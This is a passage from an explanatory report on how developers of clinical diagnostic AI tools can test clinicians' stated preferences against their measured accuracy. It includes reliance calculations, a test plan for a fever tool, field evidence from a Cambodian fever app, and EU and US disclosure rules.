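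The researchers calculated how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons. The measure is 0 if the features don't help and close to 1 if they predict the choices almost perfectly. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. When the scores are scaled to add up to 100%, the first group accounts for 51.6%, the second for 48.3%, and cautious behaviour, such as refusing to answer, for 0.1%.

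All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal, and answers that clinicians rated as accurate also tended to be clear and complete. The percentages therefore don't mean that half of each choice was about style. Completeness is arguably also a matter of safety, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign.

Clinicians also rarely preferred an answer they had rated less accurate, doing so in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37%, they had rated the two answers equally accurate, so they chose for some other reason. However, the same person rated the answers and chose between them, and clinicians may have rated well-written answers as more accurate than they were.

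Two smaller studies show the same difficulty, and neither measured clinicians' accuracy. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) asked 14 clinicians in Bangladesh to choose between three explanations of a pregnant woman's risk. They chose the fullest in 30 of 42 cases, although the average rating for clarity was only about 3 out of 5. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians, mostly nurses, about four ways of explaining a predicted risk of death in hospital. The most popular was a written list of reasons for and against. The researchers had checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obvious errors, so the survey couldn't show whether clinicians would notice one.

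Clinicians' preferences can even conflict with their own reasoning. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, gave eight physicians at two German epilepsy departments ten cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians wrote their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three automatically generated explanations. They preferred the one that named two findings supporting the diagnosis and gave low ratings to one that ruled out the alternatives, although ruling out the alternatives was the second most common pattern in their own written reasoning.

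A team that went by the ratings would have dropped a form of argument that these physicians use. The low ratings may have been due to the wording, because the software filled in the same template for every patient. In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they were reluctant to repeat the tool's explanations to a colleague because they had been given no information about its reliability. The study could not show whether any explanation improved diagnoses, since the physicians had already made theirs, and all eight agreed on the correct one in eight of the ten cases.

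Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, measured both clinicians' opinions and their accuracy. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics in China each judged five patients with a tool called AICare and five without it, estimating the risk of death within a year or of premature birth. AICare plots a patient's risk over time and lists the findings behind it, so it offers much of what clinicians elsewhere had asked for. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence when they used it.

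The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, all in one nephrology department. These clinicians gave 29 correct answers out of 40 with AICare (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The five seniors did better with the tool, while the three juniors did slightly worse, with 9 correct answers out of 15 compared with 11 without it. Across the whole study, junior clinicians rated the tool more useful than senior clinicians did. The numbers are too small to show that it misled the juniors, but a tool that makes clinicians more confident without making them more accurate would be dangerous.

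Small studies of opinion are common in this field. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and concluded that the practical value of explanations remains under-explored.

### Calculating the effect of an explanation

Appropriate reliance, or following the tool only when it is right, takes two figures to measure, because clinicians who always obey the tool and clinicians who always ignore it could have the same overall accuracy. Researchers need to know how often clinicians are right when the tool is right, and how often they are right when it is wrong. If the tool is right in a share a of cases, then

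overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the tool is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the tool is wrong)

Suppose a tool is right in 80% of cases. Without an explanation, clinicians are right 85% of the time when the tool is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. With an explanation, the figures are 90% and 30%, because the explanation makes the tool more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. The clinicians' overall accuracy is 78% both without the explanation (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50) and with it (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30).

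A trial that reported only the total number of mistakes would show no effect from the explanation, because clinicians would make 220 mistakes per 1,000 patients with or without it. But with the explanation, they would make more mistakes when the tool was wrong (140 instead of 100) and fewer when it was right (80 instead of 120).

The balance changes with the tool's accuracy.

| Share of cases in which the tool is right | Clinicians' accuracy without the explanation | With the explanation |
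|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 87% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 60% | 71% | 66% |

In this example the explanation adds 5 points when the tool is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the tool is right more than 80% of the time. A tool that is right 80% of the time at a referral hospital may be right only 60% of the time at a clinic that sees patients on the second day of a fever. The explanation would then have no net effect at the hospital but a net loss of 5 points at the clinic.

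Always accepting the tool's answer would give 80% accuracy in the middle row, slightly better than clinicians achieved either way. This resembles the trials in which a language model alone did better than doctors who used it. But in the bottom row, always accepting the answer would give only 60%, so clinicians' own judgement is useful when the tool is weak.

These invented figures are more pessimistic than the results of Jabbour and colleagues, whose heat maps did no measurable harm. Persuasive explanations may do harm, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of physicians using a language model to assess skin conditions, reports in its title that accuracy and misplaced reliance can rise together.

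Any such calculation also needs the accuracy of clinicians working without the tool. Cases the tool gets wrong are often hard for clinicians too, so 50% accuracy when the tool is wrong may be no worse than clinicians would achieve alone on the same cases.

### What explanations might be for, besides accuracy

Clinicians may have good reasons for wanting an explanation even if it doesn't improve their diagnoses. They remain accountable for the decision and may have to justify it to a colleague or a court. Some want to learn from the tool, and the internists McDuff and colleagues interviewed thought AMIE could be useful in training. Participants in Hou and Wang's survey thought written reasons would help them talk to patients.

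Teams can test these benefits too. They could check whether clinicians learn from explanations by giving them new cases a month later without the tool. Accountability and honest conversations with patients depend on whether the explanation gives the actual reasons for the prediction. In Hou and Wang's survey, GPT-4 wrote the reasons for another model's prediction. A doctor who repeated them to a family would be giving plausible medical reasons, but not necessarily the ones that produced the prediction.

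Another defence of the interviews is that researchers have mostly tested poor explanations. A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found. Sarah Jabbour, who led the 2023 experiment, said afterwards that better explanation tools were needed. The step-by-step reasoning in the radiology experiment was much more helpful. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of members of the public reading radiology reports, people who had been wrong sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing a wrong prediction explained, apparently because the explanation made them think again.

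This defence is sound but limited. Clinicians have asked for error rates, evidence against a diagnosis and a description of the training patients, and a failure of heat maps is not evidence for or against the usefulness of any of these.

Better explanations may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a language model's step-by-step reasoning resembles human thought, so readers may defer to it even though the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They report no experiment of their own, and the radiology result suggests that their advice to discourage such explanations altogether is too strong. But the risk they identify is the one a test most needs to measure.

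### A test plan for a fever tool

A team that has built the tropical-fever tool may want to know whether to show the information clinicians requested. The simplest useful test compares three versions of the same case: the patient's details alone, the details with a ranked list of diagnoses, and the details with both the list and the requested information, such as the findings for and against each diagnosis.

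| Part of the test | What the team does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Recruits 60 from the intended sites, none of whom took part in the interviews | Interviewees have already shaped the tool and may favour it |
| Cases | Uses 24 patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records played no part in training | The tool may do unusually well on patients it was trained on |
| Versions | Shows each clinician eight patients in each version, and rotates the versions among clinicians | Every patient appears in every version, but nobody sees a patient twice |
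| Wrong advice | Includes three patients in each group of eight for whom the tool's first choice is wrong | Accuracy with wrong advice needs its own estimate |
| Instructions | Says that the tool makes mistakes, but not how often or where | Clinicians on a ward would know no more than this |
| Results | Reports accuracy separately for right and wrong advice | The overall figure can hide a change in reliance |

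Earlier studies show why these details matter. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which it lists as a limitation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after getting AI help on the same day, so a second look could explain some of any improvement. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* is a better model for choosing cases, because the AI's list included the correct diagnosis for exactly half of the 16 cases its 22 physicians read.

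The wrong advice should be real mistakes that the tool made on past patients, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Three wrong answers in eight is probably far more than the tool would give in use, so clinicians may become suspicious during the test. The team can correct for the higher error rate by putting the two accuracy figures into the formula with the tool's true error rate at each site, but this doesn't correct for the suspicion.

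The team could add a few cases in which the advice is right but the explanation is nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did something similar, shuffling the findings and their weights in ten cases without telling the physicians. If clinicians do equally well with real and scrambled explanations, they aren't using the content and may simply be reassured that an explanation is there.

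Sixty clinicians are enough to detect a large effect. With three answers each, they would give 180 answers to wrong advice for each version. If they were right 50% of the time without the requested information and 30% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would be roughly 10 to 30 points. In practice it would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. Recruiting that many is realistic, since *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* had 97 participants, who completed 556 case evaluations.

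Small effects take many more people. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a calculation for a trial in which each physician is in only one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference, the researchers needed 35 physicians per group, assuming that individual scores had a standard deviation of 24 points. The usual formula is

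n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

which gives 2 × 7.84 × (24/16)² ≈ 35. For an 8-point difference it gives about 141 per group, and for 5 points about 361. Letting every clinician try every version reduces these numbers, because differences in skill between clinicians then matter less. Even so, a team with 16 volunteers can't establish that an explanation is harmless.

Before looking at the results, the team should write down what would make it remove the information. It might keep the information on the first screen only if, at every intended site, clinicians are at least as accurate overall with it as without it, given the tool's error rate there. The team should also limit how much worse clinicians may do when the tool's advice is wrong. If a mistake could be fatal, a small average gain may not justify that loss.

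Written cases leave out the patient, the interruptions and the need to gather the facts. A team that gets a good result with them could repeat the test in simulated consultations before running a trial in routine care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used simulated consultations to test a tool that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient.

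At the end of the test, the team should ask the clinicians which version they preferred and compare their answers with their scores. If most preferred the version with the requested information but diagnosed less accurately with it, the team could move that information behind a click, or show it only after clinicians have entered their own diagnosis. The team would then have to test the revised version with clinicians who haven't seen the old one.

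## What has to come from other sources

Clinicians can't supply some of the facts a developer needs, however good the interviews are. A doctor who sends a scrub typhus patient home with a diagnosis of dengue may never learn of the mistake, so she can't tell an interviewer how often she makes it.

| What the team needs to know | Why clinicians can't report it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the tool is wrong, and for which patients | Many errors never come to light | Validation data from each kind of site, and the developers |
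| What staff do when the waiting room is full | They describe the usual procedure, or what they mean to do | Observation and usage logs |
| What patients and families need | They see patients only briefly, and from the other side of the desk | Interviews with patients and families |
| What the tool must disclose | Few have had reason to read the law | Official texts |

### Errors that nobody sees

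Clinicians complained about late and false alerts from the Epic sepsis score because they had seen both. The score also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in the Michigan test, but missed patients were not among their main complaints, since a missed patient sets off no alert for staff to notice.

To find such errors, the team has to compare the tool's output with the confirmed diagnosis for every patient, including those the tool did not flag, and report the results by group. For example, if 9% of the scrub typhus patients in a validation study arrived before day 4 of fever, and the tool detects 60% of them and 93% of the others, its overall sensitivity is 90%. That is what the Indian fever physicians asked for, but the tool misses four in ten of the early patients, whom no antibody test can help. Developers can also say which patients they left out of the training data and who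 labelled the rest, though the AI experts in the Dutch study admitted that developers tend to describe limitations vaguely.

People who use a tool every day find some of its weaknesses. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 39 people, including 11 consultant radiologists and 12 patients with chest diseases, about software that marks and measures lung nodules on CT scans in British hospitals. One consultant had learned that the software could miss even large masses where the blood vessels meet the centre of the chest, and that it struggled inside the main airways. Radiologists who knew this checked those areas with particular care. Clinicians could hardly have warned of these weaknesses before anyone had used the software.

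Interviewees also described changes in their habits. One radiologist no longer did the most thorough checks, trusting the software to mark anything that looked like a nodule. At hospitals with weak connections, doctors on call sometimes read urgent scans without the software because its results arrived too late. Experienced radiologists said they could ignore false marks, but feared that less experienced colleagues would send patients for needless follow-up scans.

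The interviews don't show whether patients were better off. A radiologist who has stopped checking can't know what the checks would have found, so someone has to review a sample of scans on which the software marked nothing. Farič and colleagues collected no performance data, and the hospitals did not share counts of false positives and false negatives, even though a system upgrade at one hospital caused a configuration problem that made the software perform worse. The company's project manager supplied the researchers' first contacts, and 27 clinicians never replied, so the generally favourable opinions may be more favourable than those of users as a whole.

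### A fever app in rural Cambodia

EDAM is an app that guides staff at Cambodian health centres through a consultation with a feverish patient. It uses rules its designers wrote rather than a trained model, but it makes the same demands on staff as a diagnostic AI tool would. Staff check for danger signs, measure blood oxygen, answer questions about symptoms and test for malaria. If the illness looks like an upper respiratory infection, they also test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker that tends to rise with bacterial infection. The app then suggests a diagnosis and advises whether to give antibiotics or refer the patient to hospital.

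Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, tested whether the app reduced antibiotic use. They randomly assigned 15 of 30 health centres in Battambang province to use it, while the rest carried on as usual. They enrolled 4,752 patients between May 2024 and January 2025.

| | With the app | Usual care |
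|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,324 | 2,428 |
| Prescribed antibiotics | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| Referred to hospital at the first visit | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Fully recovered within a week | 94.9% | 93.8% |

The trial detected no effect on prescribing. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.64, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 1.99, so the results are compatible with either a large fall or a rise in prescribing.

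The interval is so wide because patients at the same centre tended to get the same treatment. One centre prescribed antibiotics to nobody and another to 95.7% of its patients. When patients within a centre are alike, each extra patient adds little information. The usual approximation is

effective number of patients = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where N is the number of patients, m is the number per centre, and the ICC, or intra-cluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike patients at one centre are. The researchers had assumed an ICC of 0.025, which would have made their planned 4,560 patients worth about 955 independent ones. The ICC turned out to be 0.43, and by the same formula the 4,752 patients were worth only about 69. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

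The researchers had also expected 25% of patients in usual care to get antibiotics, less than half the true figure. Counting prescriptions at the 30 centres for a few weeks would probably have exposed both errors.

The app's records show how often staff followed its advice.

| Advice | Patients | Staff followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Give antibiotics | 813 | 75.7% |
| Withhold antibiotics | 1,511 | 54.4% |
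| Refer to hospital | 376 | 6.7% |
| Do not refer | 1,948 | 99.0% |

If staff had always followed the advice, 35% of patients would have received antibiotics instead of 56%. These percentages don't show whether those would have been the right patients to treat.

The staff were probably right to ignore most of the referral advice. The app recommended referring 16% of patients to hospital, but only 0.3% of those whom staff did not refer were admitted or died within a week. Health workers told the researchers that some of the danger signs, which came from international guidelines, were not specific enough. The follow-up calls missed 14% of patients, and a trial of this size could not rule out rare harm. Still, when staff often overrule a tool, the tool may be wrong, so a team should check patients' outcomes before retraining the staff.

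Specialist physicians and provincial health officials helped design the rules, but the nurses, midwives and medical officers who would use them had a say only at the two-day training workshop. The researchers consider this a limitation, although they report that these health workers' opinions of the app were overwhelmingly positive.

During the trial, observers with a checklist sat in on consultations at four or five centres in each of three districts and timed every step. *Lessons from the field* (Mishra, Wynberg and colleagues, 2026) reports their findings.

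| What observers saw | What the design had missed |
|---|---|
| The assessment took a median of 29 minutes | Staff said an ordinary fever consultation took less than five |
| Inexperienced staff struggled with yes/no questions about vomiting or lethargy | Answering them means judging how severe a symptom is |
| Some staff finished the record after the patient had left, from memory | Staff were also keeping a paper logbook |
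| Managers sent trained staff to do administration or village visits | The person on duty might not know the app |

The longest steps that Mishra and colleagues name had a median of only about two minutes each, so something else must account for most of the 29 minutes. Waiting for the malaria test may be part of it, since such tests usually take at least 15 minutes to develop. If so, a shorter questionnaire would save little time, and letting staff see another patient while they wait would help more. The observers concentrated on centres that were enrolling few patients, so the typical delay may have been shorter.

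The paper logbook and the app differed most often on the severity and duration of symptoms. The differences in duration are a problem for the tropical-fever tool, which is required to interpret every result by the day of illness. The team could require the tool to ask for the onset date at the start of the consultation and to store the time of each entry. The team could then check whether dates entered after the patient left are less reliable.

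Interviews with health-centre staff would have revealed that consultations last five minutes, but not how long the app would take, because it didn't exist yet. Other fever apps have done better than EDAM. Wynberg and colleagues cite two in Tanzania, ALMANACH and ePOCT+, that cut antibiotic prescribing by 80% and 46%. Both came with extensive training and supervision in the clinics, which EDAM lacked, so the support may explain the difference as much as the software does.

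Logs don't show why staff overruled a tool, but the team can use them to choose cases for the next interviews instead of relying on clinicians to recall cases. An interviewer might say, "Last Tuesday the app advised against antibiotics for a child with a cough, and you prescribed amoxicillin. What happened?"

### Patients, families and developers

*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* provides a direct check on what clinicians leave out. Between January and August 2023, researchers interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about tools that infer a person's mental state from phones, wearable sensors, voice or facial expression. They counted how many people in each group raised each condition for trusting such a tool. These are six of the nine conditions.

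| The output should | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's own beliefs and experience | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Agree with other trusted sources | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Show which variables contributed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Have clear criteria for classifying people | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Allow for symptoms that differ between patients | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Support the clinician's judgement, not replace it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

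Clinicians alone would have produced eight of the nine headings. The main thing missing would have been what the headings mean to other people. Both clinicians and adolescents wanted the output to fit what they already knew, but clinicians often meant established diagnostic criteria, while adolescents meant how they felt. One adolescent was unsure about trusting a tool that rated them as very sad on a day when they didn't feel sad. Another said that if they began to feel what the output described, they would "latch onto the idea more". A tool might therefore influence the mood it is supposed to measure, and a clinician who sees only the output could easily miss this. A team could let patients record that they disagree with the result, and test whether seeing it changes how they rate their own mood.

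The counts are small and cover only what people happened to mention, so they don't measure how many would have agreed with a point. Seventeen of the 20 clinicians also did research or built such tools, so they may have thought of more than ordinary clinicians would. The participant table lists nine of the adolescents as having no diagnosis, so they are a weak stand-in for patients.

Developers compared what clinicians request with what clinicians go on to use. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 developers, almost certainly the same 20, since the dates and the make-up of the group match. One developer said that physicians ask for very high performance but adopt tools that save time and resemble their own practice, two qualities they seldom mention. The developer had sometimes shown physicians that their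 diagnoses fell outside the range of other doctors' and got the reply, "I want it to look like me".

This is one person's impression, and developers have an interest in believing that clinicians don't know what they want. The part about time is easy to check in usage logs, and the EDAM observations fit it. If the part about resemblance is right, there is more reason to worry that letting each doctor set the weights, as Xie and colleagues suggested, would only repeat doctors' own opinions. At least one of the developers worried that too much customisation introduces bias, and Guhan and colleagues recommend setting limits on customisation and recording the reasons for them. In a fever tool, for example, doctors might be allowed to rearrange the screen but not to hide evidence against their preferred diagnosis, a restriction few clinicians would think to ask for.

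### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give whoever deploys them instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, foreseeable risks, and the arrangements for human oversight and maintenance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and describe the training data. Most diagnostic AI tools are high-risk because the Act's high-risk category includes medical devices that need an outside body's approval.

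These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment or border control, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that this date applies to medical devices. Developers of a tool for sorting emergency patients need legal advice on which date applies, because the Act's list of uses includes emergency triage.

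Two provisions could narrow the duties. A provider that lawfully sold a model of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Article 13, where device law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. European device law already requires instructions for use, so a developer can't simply wait until 2028.

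In the United States, the duties depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance, explains which software does not. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued only 23 days earlier. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

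- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by disclosing the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data.

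A fever tool that ranks diseases from symptoms and blood counts could probably meet all four conditions, if the team can show that the decision isn't time-critical. The tool becomes a device if it also analyses doctors' photographs of a possible eschar. A sepsis alert is a device in any case, because it supports an urgent decision that leaves no time to review the reasons. Analysing trends, which clinicians often request, can also make a tool a device. The guidance treats software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a device, but not software that suggests fluids from daily blood results.

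The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors for devices recommends having at least 15 people from each distinct user group do the critical tasks with the final product in realistic conditions. SATURN's five GPs would not have been enough. This kind of test shows only whether people can operate the software safely.

Since January 2025, a separate US health department rule has required makers of certified health record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its inputs, unsuitable uses, fairness checks and performance. The maker may state that no information is available for some of these, such as validation by outsiders. The department proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, so a team should check whether it still stands.

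| What clinicians ask for | EU AI Act, Article 13 | FDA guidance on decision support | US rule on record software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the training patients were | Where appropriate | Yes | Yes |
| Performance for patients like theirs | Where appropriate | Yes, with untested groups | Partly, through fairness measures |
| When not to use the tool | Known risks | Intended users and patients | Yes |
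| What is missing for this patient | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Evidence against a diagnosis | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| A result in time to use it | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The legal texts mostly cover facts about the tool and have little on the individual patient. A developer could therefore comply and still leave clinicians' most common requests unmet. The information the EU requires also goes to the deployer, usually the hospital, and may never reach the ward. The FDA guidance comes closest to what clinicians say, since it warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant facts first, with more detail available.

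### Why requirements go out of date

Many of the interviews behind current advice took place before the interviewees had much experience of AI. The 80 interviews date from 2023 and the radiology interviews from 2022. Other interviewees, such as the Australian intensive-care staff, reported using no AI tools at work, and some interviews were about risk scores.

Clinicians now also use general language models. A doctor can describe a feverish patient in ordinary words, get a ranked list of diseases with reasons, and ask why leptospirosis is not on it. This meets some older requests, at least on the surface, and creates new ones. She may want to know whether a cited study exists, whether she may enter the patient's details, and which output to trust when the language model and the hospital's tool give different diagnoses. Asking who the training patients were makes little sense for a model trained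 on a vast body of text, but its results on recent patients at her own hospital would be a useful substitute.

Some requirements go out of date faster than others. The need to work without antibody results in the first week of a fever should last until there is a better test. Assumptions about which fevers are common go out of date sooner. Mishra and colleagues note that malaria cases in Cambodia fell by 76% between 2015 and 2022, so a tool that still ranked diseases by the 2015 figures would put malaria too high. Requirements about screens and explanations probably go out of date fastest, because they depend on what users are used to.

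A team should plan a round of interviews about three months after the tool goes into use. The British radiologists got to know their software within that time, and by then staff can talk about real patients instead of making predictions. Later rounds are better scheduled in response to events than at fixed intervals.

| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tool is moving to a new kind of site or user | Interview at least two people from each new group before the move |
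| Staff overrule the tool much more or less often than before | Interview them about cases from the log |
| The developer has changed the model or its threshold | Repeat the validation, then ask users what they have noticed |
| Staff have started using another AI tool for the same patients | Watch some consultations, then ask which tool they consult first and why |
| The law or the official guidance has changed | Reread the text before the next release |
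| A new test has become available | Ask again about the decision itself, because the tool may have lost its purpose |

For example, if a cheap and reliable ten-minute test for scrub typhus reached the district hospitals, doctors there would have little use for an estimated probability of that disease. They might still want help with leptospirosis, or with patients whose tests all come back negative.
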